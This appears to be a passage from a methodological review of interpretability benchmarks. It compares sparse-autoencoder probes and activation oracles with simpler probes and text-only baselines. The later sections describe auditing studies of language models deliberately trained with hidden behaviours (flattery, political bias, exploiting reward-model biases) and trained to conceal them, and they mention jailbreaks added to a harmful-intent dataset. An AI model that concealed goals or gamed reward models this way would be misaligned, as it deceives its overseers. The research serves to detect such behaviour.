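Researchers use the interpretability tasks that exist or that they know how to build, rather than sampling at random from all possible tasks. One could therefore object that the ±9.8 interval doesn't correspond to any population of tasks, and that only the fixed-task interval is legitimate. Miller acknowledges this difficulty for items and assumes that the questions came from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. That assumption is even harder to defend for six tasks than for 200 items.

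The objection is correct about the sampling, but without a population of tasks, the ±2.3 interval supports claims about these six tasks only. An author who claims more cannot reject the wider ±9.8 interval on the grounds that the tasks were not randomly sampled. If the tasks were chosen for convenience, even the wider interval is usually too narrow, because it allows for chance in the choice of tasks but not for a choice that favours one method. If the team deliberately chose tasks as different from each other as possible, the results may vary more across those tasks than across the population, and ±9.8 would then be too wide.

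In a middle case, an auditing team has a list of twelve tasks and tests six chosen at random. Survey statisticians multiply the variance between tasks by (1 − t/T), where t is the number tested and T is now the number on the list. With six of twelve, the interval is about ±7.2. If the team tests all twelve, the between-task term becomes zero and only the uncertainty over items remains. Qiu found that leaving out such corrections made predictions of the spread wrong by 13% to 35%. A team that can list its tasks can therefore defend itself against the objection, and may also get a narrower interval.

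Most teams cannot write such a list, but they can describe how they chose their tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues kept the 100 assignments that current models found difficult, so their intervals apply to assignments that pass the same filter.

A fair summary of the six-task table would be: "On these six tasks the new method led by 2.0 points on average (95% interval over items, −0.3 to +4.3). The difference on individual tasks ranged from −6 to +20 points, and six tasks are too few to show whether the method would lead on others." The author can add the random-task interval if the text explains that this interval treats the tasks as if they were a random sample. With three or four tasks, it is better to print the separate differences and omit that interval, because its width then depends almost entirely on a poorly estimated s.

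The data much more strongly support the narrower claim that the new method leads on task A, because that lead remains significant even after correcting for six tests. If the team suspects that a particular property of task A explains the lead, it can build ten more tasks with that property and ten without it, then test whether the lead is larger on the tasks that have it.

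## Sparse autoencoder probes against logistic regression

Sparse autoencoders are the best-documented case of a promising interpretability method that failed to beat an older one. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 tasks, far more than most interpretability papers use. Because an SAE loses some information about an activation, the researchers expected SAE probes to do slightly worse when correct labels were plentiful. They hoped that using only a few features would keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data when labels were scarce or wrong.

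### The quiver of arrows

The main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the researchers trained five kinds of baseline on the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
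- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

They also trained six SAE probes, from three dictionary sizes and two numbers of features (16 and 128).

They then asked how much a researcher would gain from having SAE probes available as well as the baselines. They called this test the quiver of arrows, where each method is an arrow. For each task, the researcher first considers only the baselines, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and records its AUC on the test data. The researcher then adds the SAE probes to the quiver, picks again by validation AUC, and records the test AUC of the new choice. The gain is

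gain = test AUC of the choice with SAE probes − test AUC of the choice without them

Adding SAE probes to the available methods can reduce test performance. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher who chooses between them by validation AUC picks the SAE probe, and the test AUC is 0.02 lower than with logistic regression. A team that reported the higher of the two test scores would never record that loss.

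With plentiful, balanced data, the selection rule picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. On the other 99 tasks, adding SAE probes didn't change the choice, so the gain was exactly zero. Changing the overall average by 0.01 would therefore have required an average change of about 0.08 on the 14 tasks. The near-zero result is good evidence that adding SAE probes to the candidate methods makes little practical difference, but it doesn't show how much the two kinds of probe differ on a typical task.

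Kantamneni and colleagues raise another concern about their rule. With six extra SAE probes to choose from, a researcher is more likely to pick one that got a lucky validation score but does worse on the test data. To check whether this explained the result, Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the best SAE probe directly with the baseline. The SAE probe still had the lower average AUC.

Many of the 113 tasks are similar, so they provide less independent evidence than 113 unrelated tasks would. In 21 of them, the probe must detect whether a sentence contains a particular phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card", and in 15 it must identify a fact about a person, such as their occupation. Logistic regression scores close to 1 on many of the phrase tasks, so another method cannot do noticeably better on them. The harder conditions were meant to make such improvements possible.

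### Four harder conditions

| Condition | What the researchers varied | How they compared the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | 8 tasks with altered test examples | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

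The quiver rule works only if the validation data resemble the test data. If a third of the validation labels are wrong, for example, a high validation AUC partly reflects the probe's agreement with the wrong labels. The researchers therefore compared two fixed methods in the last two conditions.

In the first three conditions, SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of difficulty. The quiver rule picked them on up to 40 tasks in some settings, but that count is inflated because several methods often had a perfect validation AUC when there were very few training examples, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. They repeated the first three conditions on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and reached the same conclusion, although SAE probes had a larger advantage on a few tasks than they had on any task with Gemma.

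Meaningful features should have helped most in the fourth condition, because a probe that detects the right concept should still work when the surface of the text changes. For some tasks, the researchers translated the test sentences into another language. For others, they changed people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression.

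### The "living room" feature

One of the translated tasks, detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", explains much of this failure. One SAE feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlors, has an AUC of 0.99 on this task in English. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64.

To find out why, they had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the feature's strength on each translation. It was strongest on the English phrase and did not activate at all on the French one. The label was accurate for English text, but a user could not have told from it that the feature would be weaker in other languages. Logistic regression uses the whole activation, so it can probably draw on information that English and French sentences share even when no single SAE feature captures it.

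Kantamneni and colleagues tested another explanation, that the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant features. For three of the shifted tasks, they took the eight features that best separated the training examples and asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank them by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a task about whether a passage answers a question, but it didn't help on the third task, identifying politicians. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so irrelevant features can't be the main cause.

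The feature that o1 ranked last, labelled as responding to laboratory materials, scored 0.648 on the French sentences, slightly above the living-room feature's 0.640. With 300 test examples, a gap that small is well within chance, but it is odd that a feature with an apparently irrelevant label did as well as the one with the perfect label.

### Apparent wins that vanished

In a blog post about the project, lead authors Kantamneni and Engels write that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Several times they thought they had found an advantage for SAEs, but it disappeared when they improved the comparison.

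They first saw SAE probes outperform baselines on tasks with very noisy labels. But they had selected the best SAE probe and the best baseline by test AUC, which inflates scores because the highest of several test scores is partly luck. When they selected by validation AUC instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do better on a given task, so they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

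The published study still has a leak of this kind. Kantamneni and colleagues say in an appendix that they used average test AUC to decide which SAEs and how many features to use in the main experiments. They relied on trends across many tasks, so the effect is probably small. Any effect would have favoured the SAE probes, which makes the negative result harder to dismiss.

The second apparent advantage was finding faults in datasets. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature responded to sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset wrongly labels as grammatical. The researchers had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for 25% of them. They later found that an ordinary logistic regression flagged the same kind of mistake.

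On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature agreed with the corrected labels much more often than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. A classifier with only one input can't learn much from its labels, whether they are right or wrong.

The third case involved pooling, which means combining information from all the tokens in a text. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, had reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. For each SAE feature, they took the highest value anywhere in the text, which makes sense because a high value means that the feature's concept probably came up somewhere. They pooled the baseline the same way, taking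 the highest value of each number in the raw activation. But those numbers usually have no separate meanings, so their highest values are much less informative.

Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns where in the text to look. It computes

score = Σ aₜ (xₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The probe learns two lists of numbers, q and v. The list q determines the weight aₜ of each token, and v determines what the probe detects at that token. The weights add up to 1.

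| SAE probe | Baselines it had to beat | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Pooled over tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Pooled or last token | Attention-pooled or last token | 8.7% |

In the second row, pooling made SAE probes nearly nine times as likely to win, but much of that increase came from comparing an SAE probe that used the whole text with a baseline that used only the last token. When the baseline also used the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell by more than half. A team that stopped at the second row could have reported the increase without this correction.

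The comparison also probably covered 46 tasks, not the 60 stated in the paper's text. No whole number of wins out of 60 gives 2.2%, 19.6% or 8.7%, but one, nine and four wins out of 46 give these rates after rounding, and the paper's results table lists 46 tasks. The paper does not explain the difference. In the table, a last-token SAE probe beats the last-token baseline on only one task, a set of commonsense questions, by 0.708 to 0.695.

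If methods are chosen by test AUC, the same table shows at least one pooled SAE probe beating the last-token baseline on 12 of the 46 tasks, and beating both baselines on seven. Only one of those seven leads is larger than 0.01. The reported rates imply nine and four tasks instead, presumably because the researchers chose each side's method by validation AUC.

If there were four wins in 46 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the last win rate runs from about 3% to 20%. This interval treats the tasks as a random sample, which they are not, but it is far below the 50% expected for two equally good methods if every task had a winner.

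Many of the tasks had no clear winner, though. On 22 of the 46, the better of the two baselines had an AUC of at least 0.99, and on several of those all the methods scored 1.000. An SAE win rate of 8.7% therefore does not mean that SAE probes lost on the other 91.3% of tasks. The paper would have been clearer if it had reported wins, losses and ties separately, with a margin for what counts as a tie.

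### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAE probes on a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 4,046 requests, tuned them on another 1,014, and tested them on 3,850 requests from different sources.

To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. A jailbreak is text designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent by adding instructions, such as one to only count the words. The test set included two jailbreaks and two of these instructions that did not appear in training.

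The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used only the best SAE feature did worse, and further training of the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Probes with five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on requests like those in training. The team had predicted that they would lose less accuracy than the linear probe when the requests changed, but they lost more.

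The 3,850 requests contain only two new jailbreaks, so the result is weak evidence of how either probe would handle others. The linear probe was also so close to perfect that the SAE probes could hardly have beaten it. But they could have matched it on the shifted data, and they did not.

The experiment does not independently confirm the 113-task study. Both used layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and SAEs from the same public collection, Gemma Scope, and they share two authors. If those SAEs were unusually poor at that layer, both studies would have been affected.

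SAEs did help with the experiment itself. In an early version of the data, only the harmless requests included questions, so a probe could score well by detecting question marks. The team noticed this because one of the most predictive SAE features responded to question marks. They corrected the data before the final comparison, so the linear probe trained on cleaner data than it would have without the SAE. The team admits that this slightly favours the linear probe, although they think they could have found the problem in other ways given more time.

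### Concept detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods on two tasks. The first is concept detection, which means identifying whether a text contains a given concept. The second is steering, which means making the model write about the concept, usually by changing its activations. SAEs were not competitive on either task. Simple detection methods did better, such as taking the average activation over texts with the concept and subtracting the average over texts without it. For steering, putting the request in the prompt worked best.

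SAEs could lose on detection and still win on steering, because a good classifier is not always a good control. A later comparison also found them behind on steering. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. Subtracting average activations gave a combined score of 84.5 for language and relevance, while the same subtraction on SAE features gave 42.3. The survey notes that the two methods had different layers to choose from, and that the reported scores come from layer 20 for the raw activations and layer 25 for the SAE. The 42-point gap is a fair comparison of the two complete methods as tested, but the difference in layers may account for some of it.

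### Trained dictionaries against random ones

These losses may occur because SAE features often don't correspond to the model's concepts. If so, a dictionary of random directions might do nearly as well as a trained one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest.

The comparison uses three kinds of random baseline. In one, the dictionary entries are random and fixed. In another, training can adjust the entries, but each must stay close to its random starting direction. In the third, the dictionary can change freely, but the directions that determine when each feature responds are random. The table gives results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns show the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one or five features. The editing column scores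 attempts to change one fact in the model, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

| Version | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random dictionary entries | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Entries kept near a random start | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random response directions | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

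The abstract says that random baselines "match" trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for the SAEs on both. The two baseline scores come from different versions of the baseline. The version that matches the SAEs on editing is six points behind them on probing, and the version that comes closest on probing is 17 points behind on editing. Picking the best of several random baselines for each measure favors the baselines, in the same way that comparisons often favor new methods over old ones.

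The probing result is also unresolved rather than a tie. It rests on three training runs of each version, and an approximate 95% interval for the trained SAE's lead is −0.02 to +0.08. In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues report 30 such comparisons across different models, layers and SAE types. Trained SAEs usually beat random ones, and were significantly better in 21 of the 30 on single-feature probing and in 20 of the 30 on editing. The paper says that roughly a quarter of these comparisons were not significant, but the counts give 19 out of 60, or nearly a third.

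More importantly, the trained SAE's lead over the random dictionary is small. Guessing scores 0.50 on the probing tasks, so the random dictionary gets 87% of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's score. The dictionary has 73,728 entries, so some will correlate with almost any label by chance. Finding one SAE feature that predicts a label is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned a concept the model uses.

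The same paper tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, even though these SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may behave differently, but if trained SAEs also miss rare concepts, a probe limited to SAE features will have trouble with tasks that depend on those concepts.

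### Replies to the negative results

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there on average. SAE probes might do better at another layer, and the best layer may differ from task to task. The Llama experiments don't settle this, because the researchers again used the layer where the baselines did best, though its advantage was slim. A fairer quiver would include both kinds of probe at several layers and use validation data to choose among them. This would help the case for SAE probes only if they gained more from the extra choice than the baselines did. That is possible, but neither the 113-task study nor DeepMind's experiment gives any reason to expect it.

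Marks, who had earlier used SAE features to remove bias from classifiers, argued in a comment on the DeepMind post that these experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, which is a claim about classification rather than about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, with a feature for every concept in the model, might not help a probe. He thought the results pointed more to limits of interpretability in general than to limits of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree, and list the same possibility among their study's limitations.

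Neel Nanda, an author of both studies, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if a linear probe can do it and they can't. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He also said that he lost confidence in SAEs because of several failed applications and known technical flaws, not just this experiment.

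Both arguments have force. The results are strong evidence for someone who has labels and wants a classifier, because the experiments reproduced that situation, but they are weaker evidence about whether SAE features describe the model accurately. Another commenter on the post gave the example of a model whose own concept overlaps with harmful intent but is not quite the same. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would still lose to a probe trained on the human labels. It would be fairer to test the SAE on predicting what the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request.

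Marks would accept a test in which a person reads the feature labels and decides which features the classifier may use. The experiment in which o1 ranked features by relevance was a small version of this test and produced modest gains. Marks is more hopeful about cases where no labelled data can separate a wanted concept from an unwanted one. In his example, a classifier has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, and the researcher has no data in which the two are unrelated. His team used SAE features to remove the gender information. He concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on that task, which makes it a less convincing demonstration.

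Some studies have found that SAE probes outperform ordinary ones. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the whole dictionary instead of a few features, pooled over tokens, and binarized each feature at a threshold. Their probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets, but the ordinary probes used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried binarizing features in their own pooled experiment and found that it made SAE probes worse. They did not report a test of the whole dictionary, so that part of the positive result remains unexplained.

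Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE released between October 2023 and December 2024. Probing scores rose slightly over that period, but the trend was not statistically significant, so it gives supporters little evidence that SAEs keep improving.

The strongest argument for SAEs is that they offer candidate features nobody had to think of in advance, whereas a supervised probe finds only what its labels describe. In both studies, researchers noticed faults in the data by using SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels later recovered their examples with logistic regression by running the trained probe over millions of tokens of other text and checking where it responded most. But by then they knew from the SAEs what to look for, and they found SAEs considerably easier to use because public websites already provide labels for the features. They also expect their logistic regression method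 to miss a fault that is only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

None of this is yet a measured win for SAEs. Showing one would require a different experiment, such as giving two groups of researchers the same flawed datasets and a fixed amount of time, having one group use SAEs and the other simple probes, and counting the faults each group finds.

### How a 2026 survey reconciles the results

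Lamsiyah and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to October 2026, argue that the positive and negative findings need not contradict each other, because the studies addressed different questions in different systems. They warn against attributing the difference to only one side having pooled over tokens, since both Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues tried pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues establish that the SAE advantage shrinks when the baseline can also pool well. The two studies also differed in their datasets, feature selection and classifier training, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

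The survey describes an experiment that would settle the matter by fixing the model, layer, data, number of labels and tuning effort, and varying only the pooling, feature selection and type of classifier. Until someone runs it, the survey recommends starting with a well-tuned supervised probe whenever the target is known in advance. The case for an SAE is better when researchers want to explore, or to reuse one set of features across many questions.

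That advice fits the evidence on prediction, where SAE probes beat the baselines on some tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge those wins in their abstract, but they could not find a way to combine SAE probes with baselines that consistently beat the baselines alone. Someone who must choose a method before seeing the test results therefore has little reason to do the extra work of training an SAE for a single classification task.

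## Activation verbalizers against probes and text-only baselines

Activation verbalizers are newer than sparse autoencoders, and most studies that compare them with simpler methods are smaller. In the original oracle results, a text-only method beat the oracle by a wide margin on one of four tasks. In 2026, several groups tested verbalizers on a wider range of tasks. The verbalizers rarely won, but some samples are too small to distinguish a loss from a tie or even a modest win.

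### The released oracles on new tasks

In the blog post *current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the public oracles for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. One task was to detect sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The researchers used posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and found about 200 on which Qwen3-32B reliably reversed its verdict when the user added an opinion. Its written reasoning then supported the new verdict without mentioning the user's opinion. The oracle had to detect from the activations whether that opinion had influenced the verdict.

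In their summary, Jakkli and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.55 for the oracle and 0.77 for a probe on the same activations. They mention the 200 prompts in the same paragraph, so a reader would assume that the test used all of them. They later describe a test set of 10 prompts with the user's opinion and 10 without. On that set, the oracle's AUC is 0.60 when it reads the whole reply. The 0.55 is for a different task, predicting which of two answers the model was about to give.

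The size of the test set matters a great deal here. A standard formula for the standard error of an AUC of A, with n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, is

SE = √([A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₀ − A²)] / (n₁n₀))

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₀ = 2A² / (1 + A). With 100 examples of each kind, an AUC of 0.60 would have an interval of ±0.08, and the oracle would be clearly worse than 0.77. With 10 of each kind, the interval is ±0.25, or 0.35 to 0.85. The smaller set is the one that applies, so the oracle could be guessing or could be as good as the probe. Several replies to each prompt would narrow the interval only a little, because replies to the same prompt are not independent.

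The probe's score is no more reliable. Jakkli and colleagues measured it on the probe's own training data and warn that 0.77 is probably too high. But it is oddly low for a training score on a sample of 20. A linear probe on a model this large has thousands of weights, one for each number in an activation, and can normally separate 20 examples perfectly. The researchers presumably trained it on more examples, such as many tokens from each reply, or restricted its weights.

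The probe may also have had an easier task. The model consistently gave one answer without the user's opinion and the other with it. If those were the same two answers in every example, a probe could learn from the labels that one of them meant "sycophantic", without detecting sycophancy. The oracle had no labelled examples, so it could not learn this shortcut.

| Test | Sample | Oracle | Comparison | Verdict |
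|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect sycophancy | 10 + 10 prompts | AUC 0.60 | Probe: 0.77 on its training data | Unresolved |
| Name the missing information in a puzzle | 54 text segments | 0 or 1 correct | None | Failure, with no baseline |
| Choose why the model changed course | 15 questions | 66% | Text only: 47% | Unresolved |
| Detect that a model is hiding censored facts | 9 answers | 5 correct | Text only: 5 correct | Unresolved |

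In the missing-information test, the researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a key fact. They gave the oracle activations from identical, uninformative stretches of text, such as "That means we only need to", placed in either context. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of 54 cases. It identified the missing fact zero times according to the detailed results and once according to the summary. Either count puts its success rate below about 10%, so the failure is well established despite the small sample. The cause is less clear, because nobody trained a probe on the same activations and they may not have contained the information.

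The oracle's best result against a text-only baseline came from multiple-choice questions about why a model was abandoning its line of reasoning. The oracle got 10 of 15 questions right (66%), and the baseline, a language model, got 7 (47%). The Wilson interval for the oracle runs from 42% to 85%, which excludes the 25% expected from guessing but includes the baseline's score. Even if the oracle got right every question that the baseline did, plus three more, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.25.

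The baseline also saw only the words at the point where the activations came from, often just "Wait" and a punctuation mark, whereas an activation can carry information from everything before it. An auditor who already has the transcript would want to know whether the oracle beats a model that reads all of it. The same limitation affects the oracle's wins at predicting neighbouring words. For the preceding word, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.45, against 0.20 for the baseline. Much of the oracle's training taught it to recover nearby text, so this win is weak evidence that it can recover deeper information.

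A larger experiment on the same kind of event covered 2,300 points where a model changed course. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason about 10% of the time. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They also report that a text-only model given the question and the words at that point explained 51 cases, apparently out of 181, and that the oracle did better. That would be 28% for the text-only model, well above the oracle's 10%, so the oracle could have done better only if the 181 were mostly cases it had already got right. A baseline tested on the oracle's successes can't beat it, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better overall.

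To see what the successes depended on, the researchers changed the earlier reasoning in 15 cases but kept the words at the probed point the same. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in eight of them, each time by repeating a keyword from just before that point. Text inversion would produce this pattern, although a correct explanation will often share words with the nearby text anyway.

The most promising result for the oracle involved steering. The researchers added a small "pirate" direction to a model's activations, too weak to change the generated text noticeably. A language model given only the text found nothing unusual, but the oracle's output mentioned the sea and adventure. The researchers tested only one concept and didn't report a comparison with a simple probe for it.

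For the censored topics, Jakkli and colleagues tested an oracle without activations, a control that other studies often omit. It detected hidden information in seven of nine answers, compared with five for the oracle with activations. An oracle can therefore succeed without activations, though nine answers are too few to show that activations make it worse. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference abstract, recommends this control for all future evaluations and describes the oracles as at or near chance on every task where text inversion cannot help. That description is too strong for the sycophancy result, which is compatible with an AUC of 0.85.

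### The dispute about answering "No"

Bauer and colleagues replied that the near-chance results were largely a calibration problem, caused by the oracle's tendency to answer "No". They cited their own sycophancy task, where the oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83.

This explanation doesn't fit the result it is meant to explain, because Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUC, not an accuracy. There is one way in which both sides could be right. If the team computed its AUC from the oracle's final answers instead of from its underlying scores for "Yes" and "No", the AUC reduces to

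AUC = (share of positives answered "Yes" + share of negatives answered "No") / 2

and an oracle that always says "No" gets 0.50. Jakkli and colleagues do not say which calculation they used.

Both experiments drew on the same collection of posts about disputes, but Jakkli and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, while Bauer and colleagues appear to have used the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The questions put to the oracle probably differed, and the number of activations may have differed too. Jakkli and colleagues used only cases in which the written reasoning never mentioned the user's opinion. If some of the reasoning in Bauer and colleagues' task did mention it, the oracle could have succeeded there by text inversion.

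The results may not conflict, since 0.83 lies inside the interval of 0.35 to 0.85 around the earlier 0.60. Running one oracle on all 200 prompts and scoring it both ways would settle most of the disagreement. With an AUC of 0.83, the oracle detects something, but it may not do so better than a simpler method. Adding a probe tested on fresh examples would help check this.

Bauer and colleagues make a stronger case that some tests give oracles too few activations. When asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen3-8B, a baseline given only the full text, did about as well as the oracle with 20 activations and worse than the oracle with 50. The result with 50 activations is the clearest reported win over a baseline that had the full text, although 2.10 is still a poor score and a more capable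 text-only model might have done better than Qwen3-8B.

They also recommend sampling ten answers and keeping only those on which most samples agree. On a secret-word task, this raised the oracle's accuracy on the questions it answered from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it then answered only 19.4% of them. If unanswered questions count as failures, its success rate fell to about 18%. Comparing the 94.3% with a baseline's accuracy on all the questions would make the oracle look far better than it was.

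### Trained oracles, probes and retrieval

When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on the difficult reasoning tasks assembled by Ivanova and colleagues, the oracles matched linear probes quite consistently but never significantly exceeded them. Bauer and colleagues give no scores or margin for this comparison, so "matched" may include both ties and unresolved results. Still, these experiments give someone who has labels and needs a classifier no reason to choose the oracle, which takes far more compute to train and run.

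A footnote describes a control that bears more directly on text inversion. The team trained a model on the same objective but gave it all the text up to the relevant point instead of the activations, and it performed similarly to the oracle. They ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and say they are too uncertain about it to offer it as strong evidence.

The text-only model was a copy of the target model, so it could compute the same activations as it read. Even if the result held up, an oracle could still show that a particular activation contains a piece of information, or help to audit a different model. But Bauer and colleagues accept that it would then have no advantage for monitoring.

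Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, compared the oracle with another simple method. They stored about 26 million activations from 3,900 documents alongside the text each came from. Given a new activation, a language model agent searches for similar ones, guesses a concept from their texts, builds a probe for that concept, subtracts it from the activation, and searches again. On 200 bills from the US Congress and 200 Wikipedia passages, the agent identified more of the main concepts than the released oracle or an SAE. In a test of whether an activation contained a named concept, the agent's AUC was 0.10 higher than the oracle's on hard negatives, which are related texts without the concept.

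These results are less secure than they may look from the number of stored activations. The detection test covers ten concepts and about 48 hard negatives in total. On the bills, performance became strong only after the researchers added legal documents to the original collection, which had too few. They excluded the test bills, and being able to add documents without retraining is an advantage of the method. But the agent received help with this subject that the oracle did not, so the comparison favours the agent.

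### Agents auditing models with planted behaviours

Another way to judge a verbalizer is to measure whether it helps an agent do a task. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, with four versions for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour using either documents describing it or example conversations, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

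The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 for each target model.

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs, while the best tool reached 58.0% without using activations. In this tool, a second language model writes many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The tool's lead of 22.5 points has an interval of ±4.5 if all runs are independent, and at most about ±18 if the 16 runs on each model always agree, so the tool wins across these models on either assumption. Its lead is less certain for new kinds of behaviour, because the comparison includes only 14 kinds.

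Five tools operated on activations: an activation oracle, an SAE, the logit lens, and two kinds of steering. The table compares their average success with that of chat alone. Each row covers 14 models.

| Source of the behaviour | Training not to confess | Average gain from activation tools (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
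| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

An unpaired interval for each row is about ±7 points, so none of the four differences is a clear win or loss. Comparing results model by model would probably narrow the intervals. The four differences average almost exactly zero, but the tools may help on some models and hurt on others. Results also varied between tools. One kind of steering, meant to make the model more honest, cut the agent's success to 22.3%, while the other four tools averaged about 3 points above chat alone. The oracle was one of the two strongest tools, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

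Another reason for caution about the gain in the top row is that Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the models to develop and tune their tools, and the reported success rates appear to include those 12. All 12 came from the two groups with weaker training not to confess. Their example of an SAE helping an agent uses one of these models, which opposes AI regulation. The agent's success rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8 with the SAE, 14 with the oracle, and 15 with either of two text-only tools. The text-only tools could have benefited from the same tuning, so the tuning doesn't explain why they did best.

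The results also depend on how well an agent uses its tools. In two thirds of runs, agents with the plain text-completion tool never called it. The plain text-only tools did no better than chat, and only the versions in which a second model generated the inputs did well. With an SAE, the agent sometimes saw features that pointed to the hidden behaviour but failed to follow them up. A more capable auditor might therefore get more from the same oracle, but the text-only tools won this comparison of complete tools.

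The strongest positive result for a verbalizer comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who gave NLAs to an agent auditing a single model. That model had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's replies during training. The documents listed 52 biases in reward models. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An audit succeeded if the agent established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

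Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. They also did better than agents without one when both could search all the training data. SAEs helped in neither case. But when the agent could search only the part of the data that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs didn't significantly raise the number of individual biases agents found.

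Several choices may have helped the NLA on this model. Its developers started it as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford documents. They chose a layer where earlier research on the model had located a feature for reward-model bias, and an NLA at a later layer did not mention the concept. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know the right layer in advance. The developers also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals. That change seems reasonable, since the old rules gave too little credit to sound reports, but it can help only agents that examine those internals.

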